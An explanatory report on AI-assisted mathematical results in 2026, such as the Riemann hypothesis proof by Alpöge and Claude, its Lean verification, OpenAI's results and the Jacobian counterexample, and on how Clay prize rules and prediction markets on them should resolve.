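In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Sumner's later messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

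The second attempt produced a result on a related problem. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of the non-trivial zeros lie on the line. Claude raised this figure to 67.2% by combining recent work by four mathematicians with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. It used a quadratic form, a formula that assigns a number to each function in a certain space. Zeros on the line correspond to a part of the space where these numbers are positive, and zeros off the line to a part where they are negative. An inequality about the form then limits how many zeros can be off the line.

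This was a long way from a proof. Even 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because a proportion can reach 100% in the limit while infinitely many exceptions remain. Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American described the model as having quickly given up on the conjecture and turned to a similar-sounding question.

OpenAI came closer on October 6, when it released hundreds of results in one day. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports 377 results, while Häggström gives 722 manuscripts. One result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the claim that no zeros have a real part above some fixed number smaller than 1. That number may be well above ½, so the proof doesn't show that the zeros lie on the line.

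Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that "the vast majority" of the consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this weaker one. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but OpenAI's model combined ideas they already knew. Six weeks later the Metaculus estimate for the full hypothesis was still 2035, although the model's success with known ideas could have been a reason to expect a proof soon.

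### A proof without a paper

Alpöge's timeline of the work starts on the day of OpenAI's release, with one of the company's other results, and ends on November 16. He announced the proof four days later in a short note. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that it came with 175,187 files of Lean code, which run to about 17 million lines and contain around 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments. There was no conventional paper. Alpöge and Claude had drafted a prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it.

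The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions in that setting, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats, so the equation can't have too many solutions.

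The obstacle is that "vanishing many times over" has no obvious meaning for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for imitating it, a long chain of "theta lifts". A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function on one space into a symmetric function on another, and each lift stands in for one more repetition of a zero. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts. Specialists understood little of the note's outline, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. One of them wrote that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

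### What the checkers verified

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes them: whether the code compiles, whether the Lean version of the theorem means the same as the ordinary one, whether the code really proves that theorem, and whether it passes only because of a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each logical step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities dated November 21, answers all four in the proof's favor.

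The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it before anyone had a proof. This is a big advantage over having the author of a proof also write the formal statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers then wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. This step guards against code that quietly redefines a term to make the theorem easy.

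To rule out a bug in Lean, people ran the exported proof through several other checkers, some written in other programming languages. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, on large computers, one independent checker took 28 minutes with 80 processor threads and another took just over three minutes. Sutherland also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contains no hidden assumption.

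Maier noted that some of the slowest runs had not finished on November 22. They became less important on November 25, when Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof with the same theorem statements in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the short version had passed every check by the next day, including checks by six different kernels.

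A person still has to read the statement and decide whether it matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause. Every s with ζ(s) = 0, other than 1 and the negative even numbers, must have real part ½. Without the clause on negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0.

The formal statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value at that point, while every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. If it had given 0, the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been trivially false without the exclusion. An early version lacked it, and Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem.

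Alpöge's code also proves a generalized Riemann hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Mathematicians often use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about many more functions. None of the Manifold markets on the Riemann hypothesis depends on the extension to Dirichlet L-functions.

Lean also can't make a proof understandable. Nobody, including Alpöge, could explain this one from beginning to end in the days after its release. Michael Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with help from three AI tools, derives the hypothesis from thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. Alpöge published no written proof, which avoids one difficulty that Torres describes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond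 to the written one, so checking the code does little to verify the written proof.

### Who found it

The main evidence for who had which idea is Alpöge's own account, since the Lean files don't record this. He credits both himself and Claude with important parts. He writes that he was trying to combine two quite different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the right comparable setting for the real problem. After that, he writes in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the advanced theory the proof uses, and that he could only paraphrase Claude's summary of the parts in which Claude was the expert.

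This account fits the collaboration option much better than the AI option. Choosing the approach and recognizing the right analogy are substantial mathematical contributions, even if Claude did most of the technical work. Alpöge works at Anthropic, so he has some reason to be generous to Claude, but he still describes himself as steering. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, goes further, arguing that current AI could not have done it alone. Quanta Magazine also thought the result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to have needed its human guide's expertise.

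In August, Sumner gave Claude encouragement but no mathematics, and it did not find a proof. Three months later Alpöge, an expert, worked with Claude for weeks and they succeeded. This rough comparison suggests that expert help mattered, but the second attempt also had OpenAI's October results to build on and may have used a stronger model. We therefore can't tell how much difference Alpöge made, or conclude that a later model would need such help.

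A proof's byline is a poor guide to whether AI or humans did the work. OpenAI has published its recent results under the company's name, Anthropic has listed Claude as the author of some papers, and thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. A trader who followed the declaration would have to classify every AI proof as human work. Manifold's options refer to contributions, so a question's creator can ignore the byline when resolving it.

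### How the questions should resolve

None of the Riemann questions has a recorded resolution, although several are easy to decide from their wording. The market on OpenAI being first should resolve NO, because another company's employee published a valid proof before OpenAI had one. OpenAI's quasi-Riemann result was public earlier, but it proves a weaker statement. Alpöge built partly on OpenAI's work, but that doesn't change the resolution, since the rules are about who published the proof.

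On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a competing 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that people using AI models had reported problems in it. The draft supports the "pure human effort" option only if Masullo can repair the argument and somehow show that his was first.

For the market on humans, AI or both, "collaboration" is the natural answer, but the market can't resolve that way yet. The proof must be peer-reviewed and published in a prestigious journal, and there was no paper to submit when the proof was announced. If the creator keeps that rule and no journal publishes the proof in time, the market resolves N/A, and traders who correctly bet on collaboration only get their mana back. "By 2028" is also unclear, though the market's 2029 closing date suggests that the creator meant the end of 2028.

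The market on whether an AI would "write" the proof should resolve NO, because its deadline passed almost eleven months before the announcement. If the deadline had been later, the rule on Clay's acceptance would matter. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said it had not decided about the prize. The market on an "AI program" before 2035 is harder to resolve, because its title leaves open whether a program that works with a mathematician "resolves" the hypothesis, and Alpöge's account could support either answer.

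The proof also set a deadline for Manifold's *Will the first valid proofs of the Collatz Conjecture and the Riemann*, a market on whether the two problems would be proved less than a year apart. In September 2025, twelve traders had bet on it and the price was 45%. The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. The market's rules date a proof from the day academics become widely aware of it, not the day it is posted online. Those days were practically the same for Alpöge's proof, so for the market to resolve YES, a Collatz proof has to become widely known less than a year before or after November 20, 2026.

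Metaculus question 6494 avoids the problem of credit because it is about when the hypothesis is resolved, not who resolves it. The answer should be November 2026 if a computer-checked proof is enough, and later if staff must wait for a journal.

### Claude's forecast of 0.05%

Claude gave one of the worst forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted a conversation in which Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and said that anything above 0.5% would be "badly miscalibrated".

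If the chance of a proof stays the same from day to day, the Metaculus median date in 2035 implies a chance of roughly 0.9% for any 40 days. That is about 18 times Claude's figure of 0.05% and above the limit that Claude considered reasonable. A constant 0.05% every 40 days would put the median about 150 years away. The Metaculus forecasters may well have thought a proof less likely in 2026 than a constant chance implies, so the true gap was probably smaller.

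After learning the result, Claude reviewed its errors. The biggest was that it had not treated the question itself as evidence. People seldom ask about the Riemann hypothesis over a window of only 40 days unless something has prompted them, and one possibility was that somebody had already found a proof. Claude also made some smaller mistakes, and Mowshowitz called its confidence "entirely unearned". Forecasters answering the long-running questions on Metaculus had no such hint, because users had written those questions well before there was any news.

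## Questions that wait for the prize to be awarded

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis each settled a problem with a $1 million prize. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, neither proof can win the money before late 2028. Several forecasting questions, including some that people trade for real money, resolve only when the institute makes an official announcement.

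### How a proof wins the prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022, text dated September 2018) requires a solution to meet four conditions. It must have appeared in a "Qualifying Outlet", at least two years must have passed since then, mathematicians around the world must generally accept it, and it must answer the questions in the problem's official description. The institute judges the last two "in its sole discretion".

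A qualifying outlet is normally a refereed mathematics publication with a worldwide reputation. It needs a named editorial board, an editor who knows the field well enough to find a suitable referee, and a published refereeing process. It must also be listed by MathSciNet, a database of mathematical papers. Clay won't tell authors which journals qualify. It may relax these conditions if experts it chooses advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. That exception could cover a proof like Grigori Perelman's, which he put online and never sent to a journal.

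During the two years, the proof has to survive "rigorous examination" by other mathematicians. To judge whether they accept it, Clay may look at independent articles and books about the proof, conferences that discuss it and awards that recognize it. Authors can't submit a solution to Clay directly, but the institute expects any plausible one to be "effectively unmissable".

If mathematicians accept the proof, Clay decides whether it deserves detailed consideration. If so, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, and decides on the prize after the committee reports. Clay keeps these deliberations confidential for fifty years unless its boards agree to release them, and it gives no reasons to the people whose work it evaluates.

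For Navier–Stokes and P versus NP, Clay treats a proof and a disproof the same way. For the other problems, a counterexample can win the full prize if it effectively settles the question. If it rules out only a special case and the rest of the problem remains open, its finder may get only a small award from other funds.

### The earliest possible dates

If Clay relaxed its conditions and accepted OpenAI's posting of September 8, 2026 as the qualifying publication, the two-year wait would end on September 8, 2028, and the committee would still have to do its work. Under the same relaxed conditions, the wait for the Riemann hypothesis would end on November 20, 2028. If a journal has to referee the proof first, the wait starts later, so a paper published in mid-2027 could not win before mid-2029.

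The generous reading is doubtful for the Riemann proof, because Alpöge published no paper. A journal would probably have to wait for somebody to write a paper of manageable length.

Clay can change its rules, so none of these dates is absolutely certain. But its only award so far took much longer than the minimum those rules require. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that Perelman put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and that the prize followed in 2010, more than seven years later. At that pace, the Navier–Stokes prize would come in late 2033 or 2034.

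The dispute over credit could also delay or prevent the Navier–Stokes prize. Clay pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others had already published, and it can include those people in the award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are obvious candidates for inclusion. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. If Clay can't decide who deserves credit, it may award nothing, and it will reconsider only after new information has come to light and two more years have passed.

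The rules allow an award to one person or to several solvers "or their heirs", but don't mention AI systems. OpenAI doesn't intend to seek the prize, as TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* also reports. Clay could still evaluate the proof, since the process doesn't start with an application.

### Clay's response to the two proofs

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed the news that the problem had "apparently been settled" (*Navier-Stokes Announcement*, 2026). It described its process as "deliberately unhurried" and promised updates.

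The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, called the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance". Clay also expected an "arduous" journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It acknowledged that it had written its rules when formal verification was far less developed, but said that their underlying principles, correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", remained valid.

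On December 6, AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reported in its headline that Clay "withholds $1 million until humans understand it", but Clay announced no decision about the money and couldn't have awarded the prize in December 2026 anyway.

Still, the statement helps forecasters because Clay has now explained how it expects a proof to become accepted, whereas the 2018 rules require acceptance but never mention understanding. The Navier–Stokes proof comes with a written paper, so it may reach the committee before the Riemann proof, even though its authorship is harder to sort out.

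### Kalshi's contract on the next award

Kalshi is a US exchange where people trade yes-or-no contracts for real money. A contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 13 cents corresponds to a probability of about 13%. The listing *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* on Solflare, a digital wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts, requires Clay to officially announce an award before the deadline. A peer-reviewed paper without Clay's verification is not enough, but an award counts even if the winner declines the money.

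The April prices below come from Octagon AI (2026), a site that tracks Kalshi's markets, and the June prices come from Solflare. The last column applies Clay's two-year rule.

| Award announced | April 2026 | June 2026 | Latest qualifying publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 6% | 3% | End of 2024 |
| Before 2028 | 16% | 13% | End of 2025 |
| Before 2029 | 21% | 33% | End of 2026 |
| Before 2030 | 33% | 38% | End of 2027 |
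| Before 2035 | 57% | 58% | End of 2032 |

By June 2026, the first two contracts were very unlikely to pay out. Nobody had published a qualifying solution by the end of 2025, so an award before 2028 would have required a change in Clay's rules. Traders still put the chance of a payout at 13%.

The wait for a payout explains part of this. In April, a contract that pays if there is no award before 2028 cost 86 cents. The buyer would wait about twenty months to earn 14 cents, a return of roughly 9% a year before fees. That is a decent return on a nearly certain bet, so traders probably also overlooked the two-year rule. The 33% chance of an award before 2029 is also hard to justify. In June, nobody had a credible solution, and a qualifying outlet would have had to publish one within about six months.

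Trading was also thin. Octagon AI counted 5,537 traded contracts, which could pay out at most $5,537. In early February the price for an award before 2035 jumped from 49% to 74%, and two days later it had fallen to 58%. In April, buying both sides of that contract cost $1.06 for a guaranteed payout of $1, so the fair price could have been anywhere from 51% to 57%. The move from 57% to 58% by June is therefore too small to mean anything.

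The contract also counts only a "positive proof" of the original statement, not a disproof or counterexample, except in markets that explicitly allow them. OpenAI's result proves two of the four statements in Clay's official description, but it is also a counterexample to the claim that smooth flows always stay smooth. If Clay gives its next award for Navier–Stokes, traders on both sides will be able to argue that the wording supports them. P versus NP has the same problem because it asks which of two answers is right, and neither is the original claim. An award for the Riemann hypothesis would easily meet the requirement.

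Such a dispute is more serious when people have bet real money. The law firm Steptoe points out in *It's Not on the House* that every contract produces a loser, who has a reason to challenge an undefined term before regulators or in court. It advises operators to remove ambiguity before trading starts. Kalshi's clause seems meant to do that, but it makes the rules stricter and less clear than Clay's.

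Polymarket, another real-money site, had a slightly looser question. Struct's *Will a Millennium Prize Problem be solved before the end of 2025* shows that it attracted 228 traders and about $50,000 in trading. It would resolve YES only if Clay announced an award or announced "otherwise that any one of these problems has been solved". The second option made YES little more likely, because Clay's rules forbid its affiliates to accept requests to recognize a solution's status. Clay's September statement would probably not have been enough, because it included the word "apparently".

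### Play-money questions about the same problems

Most of the Manifold questions on Millennium problems don't depend on an award. The market on an AI solution before 2032 stood at 35% in July 2025, and its rules don't require Clay to recognize the result. For Manifold's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by an amateur?*, a problem counts as solved if Clay recognizes the solution or if there is a consensus that a published proof is correct. AlanTuring allows either a journal paper or a submission that Clay has accepted, but the second option can't be met because Clay doesn't take submissions.

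Manifold's *For which of the Millennium Prize Problems* is even stricter than Kalshi's contract in one respect, because the option for a problem resolves NO if the winner refuses the money, while Kalshi's contract would still pay out. Perelman declined his prize, so this is a real possibility, and OpenAI's lack of interest in the money makes it more likely for Navier–Stokes. The market has no deadline. In February 2026, with nine traders, the chance of the prize being accepted was 85% for Riemann and 64% for P versus NP. The P versus NP figure had been 82% in April 2025, with only six traders, so one person could have caused the drop.

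### The jump in the P versus NP price

Kalshi also has a market on when someone will resolve P versus NP. The writer Patrick McKenzie, whom Mowshowitz quotes, noticed that the price for a resolution before 2028 had risen from 5% to above 50% in a week. The Riemann proof had appeared during that week. McKenzie had not traded, partly because he didn't think he had a better "whisper network" than the buyers.

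Traders were evidently betting on a proof rather than on a Clay award. If the contract required the award, the new price would make no sense, since a proof would have had to be in print by the end of 2025.

Going from 5% to 50% is a very large update. The odds go from 1 to 19 to even, so the Riemann proof would have to be nineteen times as likely if P versus NP is solved before 2028 as if it isn't. This isn't absurd, because forecasters had thought a Riemann proof in 2026 very unlikely, and the proof suggested that AI was far better at mathematics than they had assumed. But traders already knew about OpenAI's results from September and October, which also suggested this.

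Mowshowitz called the jump in the 2028 price an overreaction, though he thought the old 5% had been too low and had no strong opinion on the new price. He objected more clearly to the prices for other deadlines. The market gave a 16% chance of a resolution before 2027, which was only 37 days away. He thought a resolution by then was possible but 16% was too high, and that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

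The arithmetic supports him on how the forecast spread its probability over time. If the chance of a proof were the same every day, 16% in 37 days would imply about 85% before 2028, and 50% before 2028 would imply only about 6% in the first 37 days. Traders may have thought somebody already had an unannounced proof, which would justify putting more of the probability early. They may also just have been excited. On November 23, Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) described a panic on social media that AI would solve P versus NP and break the encryption that protects banks. Only a proof that P equals NP that also provided a practical method would threaten encryption in this way, and most experts expect that P does not equal NP.

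Manifold's *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050* depends on who finds the proof as well as when. If a human solves the problem first without AI, the market resolves NO, even if an AI later finds a different proof. Kalshi's price is therefore a better guide to when the problem will be solved, while Manifold's is more useful for judging AI's role in solving it.

### Whether an award is a good test

An official award is easy to verify because Clay announces it, so nobody has to judge a proof or read a preprint. Waiting for the award also protects traders from false alarms. Physics Today's *Has another Millennium Prize math problem been solved?* (August 2010) reported that Vinay Deolalikar of Hewlett-Packard claimed to have proved that P does not equal NP. Other researchers soon found serious flaws, but a market that paid out on news reports might have resolved YES that week.

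The price of an award contract is hard to interpret, however, because it combines the chances that someone finds a proof, that a suitable outlet publishes it, that mathematicians accept it and that Clay agrees on whom to reward, all before the deadline. Clay makes that decision in private and may decline to make an award. Kalshi's contract also pays the same whether a human or an AI found the proof, so it is only indirectly a forecast about AI. Someone who correctly predicted in June that an AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2026, and bought the "before 2027" contract, will probably lose the whole stake.

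Formal proofs allow a much faster test. The Lean and Mathlib communities published their verification of the Riemann proof one day after Alpöge announced it, while Clay's rules require a wait of at least two years. A contract could pay out on such a verification if its terms named the formal statement and the people who would check it before anyone had a proof. It would still need another way to resolve for proofs that nobody has formalized.

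## A question on 129 named conjectures

In August 2025 Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who formalizes proofs in Lean, opened a Manifold market on whether an AI will solve any of 129 well-known conjectures before a given year. The market relies on mathematicians in general to accept or reject a solution, whereas a Millennium Prize depends on one institute. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to one of the conjectures, the Jacobian conjecture, and in October OpenAI released a proof of another, the Unique Games Conjecture.

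### The list and the rules

The 129 conjectures are the open problems in Wikipedia's list of conjectures as of August 1, 2025. A comment on Manifold names them all, so later changes to Wikipedia don't affect which ones count. They include three Millennium problems: the Riemann hypothesis, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. OpenAI's September proof can't settle this market because the Navier–Stokes problem isn't on the list.

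The "before 2027" option covers any proof posted by the end of 2026. A majority of the mathematical community must accept the proof but can do so later, and van Doorn planned to keep the market open long enough for disputes. A few weeks into each new year, van Doorn resolves the option whose deadline has just passed as NO, unless someone has claimed a proof.

The problem must not already have a human solution, so finding an existing proof in the literature doesn't count. It is less clear how this applies to the abc conjecture, which is also on the list. Shinichi Mochizuki claimed a proof in 2012, but most number theorists don't accept it. The rules require an AI's proof to be accepted but don't specify whether an earlier human proof must be too.

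Under the autonomy clause, a collaboration between people and AI probably doesn't count unless the AI did more than 90% of the work. Nobody can measure mathematical work that precisely, so in practice van Doorn has to judge whether the human share was negligible. If an AI produces an essentially complete proof and people only rewrite it in more readable prose, the proof clearly counts.

Van Doorn also accepts older kinds of AI such as SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a long list of true-or-false conditions, but counts translating the problem into such conditions or tinkering with the solver as human work if people do it. Van Doorn therefore expects to reject most solver proofs, and gives the Pythagorean triples problem as an example. This problem asks whether one can color every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the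 same color. In 2016 researchers used a SAT solver to show that this is impossible, after a lot of work to make the search manageable.

### The edits of March 2026

In March 2026 van Doorn added two rules. If a problem has several parts or versions, the AI must prove all the parts or the strongest version. If a proof essentially uses human work less than three months old, such as a preprint or a blog post, van Doorn may treat it as a collaboration. Citing older work doesn't count against the AI.

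No stored comment explains the edits. The rule on versions may have been added because several entries on the list are groups of conjectures, such as the Kaplansky and Hopf conjectures. Under the original rules, a trader could have claimed a win after an AI proved the easiest one in a group. The three-month rule seems meant for cases where mathematicians publish the main idea and an AI finishes the proof a few days later. The AI might then have written nearly all of the argument without having had the insight behind it. AI solutions to Erdős problems had already caused arguments about problem versions and existing human work, which may have prompted both edits.

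### Prices before the summer

| Stored copy | Traders | Before 2026 | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 16 | 17% | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| December 2025 | 19 | 3% | 13% | 23% | 56% |
| April 2026 | 24 | not shown | 29% | 42% | 60% |
| June 2026 | 31 | 0% | 21% | not shown | not shown |

In October 2025, Manifold traders gave "before 2027" an 18% chance, but almost all of that was for a solution by the end of 2025. They gave "before 2026" a 17% chance with less than three months to go, which left one percentage point for all of 2026. By December, "before 2026" had fallen to 3% and "before 2027" to 13%, so the implied chance of a solution in 2026 had risen to 10%.

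The price then more than doubled, to 29% in April. The March edits can't explain the rise, since both make YES harder to reach. They may help explain why "before 2040" fell from 91% to 82% over the same months.

Manifold's probability for "before 2027" fell from 29% in mid-April to 21% in June. One would expect most of this drop from the passage of time. If traders in mid-April thought a solution was equally likely in every remaining week of the year, their estimate would have fallen to about 23% by mid-June without any news. The other two percentage points mean little in a market with 31 traders.

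### A map that sends three points to one

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a point and compute each coordinate of a new point with a polynomial. For example, the map (x, y) → (x, y + x²) bends the plane, and (x, y) → (x, y − x²) bends it back. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, one can reverse the map near that point.

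According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. Terence Tao states it for any number of complex variables in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the general question in 1939. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts that the famous mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner claimed proofs that contained subtle errors.

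On July 19, 2026, four months before announcing the Riemann proof, Alpöge posted a map on X that sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, so the map doubles the volume of every small region and turns the region into its mirror image. Yet it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives them as (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The first is easy to check by hand, because when x and y are both 0, every term vanishes except the z in f₁, and the map gives (z, 0, 0). The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) to all three points.

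Tao used factoring to explain the number three. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into a linear factor and a quadratic. Alpöge's map is a disguised form of multiplying a linear factor by a quadratic, so three different pairs give the same cubic.

The map also refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension, since one can add coordinates and leave them unchanged. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) worked out new examples in three, four and five dimensions, including one that sends twelve typical points to the same place. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

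Checking the counterexample took hours. Anyone with a computer algebra program can multiply out the determinant and see that everything except −2 cancels. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that somebody had verified the result in Lean by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it independently with another proof assistant, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Arno van den Essen, who wrote a book on the conjecture in 2000, also accepted the counterexample, and his *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) shows how to find one by simple means.

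Much less is known about who did what. Alpöge's post, which Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces, thanks the mathematician Akhil Mathew for asking about the conjecture and "my other close friend fable for working during the world cup final". Fable is Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens noted that week that Alpöge had not published his prompts or the model's replies.

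### The counterexample under van Doorn's rules

It probably doesn't matter that Alpöge's map is a disproof, although van Doorn's rules ask for a "valid proof". A disproof is a proof that the conjecture is false, and van Doorn calls the 129 entries open problems, which an answer in either direction would close. The Pythagorean triples result was also a negative answer, and van Doorn objected only to the amount of human work in it.

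Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, considers the counterexample a much smaller achievement than a proof would have been. It mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials", according to Smithsonian magazine. That may be a fair view of what mathematicians learned from it, but van Doorn's only test of importance was whether the conjecture was on the list.

The rule on versions is more awkward, since van Doorn evidently wrote it with proofs in mind. The strongest version of the Jacobian conjecture is the one for every n. It would have been the hardest to prove but is the easiest to disprove, because one counterexample in any dimension is enough. A trader who bet NO could argue that each dimension is a separate part and that the two-dimensional part, the oldest and most studied, is unsolved. Some specialists have used the name "Jacobian conjecture" for that case alone.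 However, the rule requires all the parts *or* the strongest version, so an answer to the general question should be enough. Tao's post and Gao's paper both state the conjecture for every n.

The hardest part to settle is whether Claude did more than 90% of the work. In his post, Alpöge credits Claude with the work and claims none of it for himself, and Mathew's suggestion of the problem isn't part of the solution. But Monash Lens suggests that the difficulty lay in finding a good way through an enormous number of possible maps. If Alpöge told Claude which kind of map to look for, he may have supplied the decisive idea, and van Doorn counts comparable preparation for a SAT solver as human work. Alpöge was certainly able to give such advice, since according to Roytburg he had spent a decade using algorithms on this sort of problem. Gao's paper makes the division of work clearer with just a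 footnote, which attributes the main idea and framework to Gao and credits Claude with help on the proofs and the writing.

The three-month rule is unlikely to apply. Adrian Vasiu suspects that AI companies trained their models on an unpublished draft about the conjecture that he wrote with Alexander Borisov and Ofer Gabber, but the draft dates from January 2025, so by July 2026 it was far too old to count as recent work. Vasiu's complaint was about a different AI-written paper, which appeared the day after Alpöge's post, though Alpöge later said that the three deserved credit insofar as their work came close to the result.

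The counterexample therefore probably qualifies, but van Doorn would have good reason to ask for a transcript of the work before paying out.

### The Unique Games proof

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture depends less on such guesses. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many unknowns, each of which takes one of a fixed set of values. Every condition links two unknowns, and the value of one determines the value of the other. If the values are the hours on a clock, for instance, a condition might be that y is three hours later than x. When all the conditions can hold at once, the puzzle is easy to solve by trying values for one unknown and following the conditions from there.

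In 2002 Subhash Khot, then a doctoral student, conjectured that these puzzles become extremely hard once a few conditions have to fail. On this conjecture, for any small ε and δ and a large enough set of values, it would be NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which a share of at least 1 − ε of the conditions can hold together from puzzles in which at most δ can. If ε and δ are both 0.01, the task is to tell at least 99% from at most 1%. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximation even slightly better than the one a standard method gives.

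The proof converts any 3SAT problem into one of Khot's puzzles. 3SAT is the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a set of conditions on true-or-false variables, each involving three variables, can all hold together. If the 3SAT problem has a solution, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the puzzle's conditions can hold together, and if it has none, at most a fraction δ can. Anyone who could quickly tell the two kinds of puzzle apart could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

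*What the Machine Invented* (2026) identifies the new ingredient as a nonlinear map that labels every point in a large space of binary strings. A certain kind of random noise rarely changes a point's label, but any sufficiently rich set of linear measurements detects the noise at least one time in eight. In 2018 Barak, Kothari and Steurer proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose, but couldn't combine them with the other steps. OpenAI's Lean version has 475 files and covers the full statement. It also proves several older theorems that the argument needs, including a form of the PCP theorem, a central result on how hard it is to approximate solutions.

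### OpenAI's October release

An internal OpenAI model produced the results in the October 6 release, including the quasi-Riemann proof. The model began training on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. By September 21, it had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians on how to share the results, then put them in a public code repository, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

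Aaronson picked out a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, and a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, down from about n^2.37. Neither problem is on van Doorn's list, which contains only problems that Wikipedia's editors had listed under the name of a conjecture.

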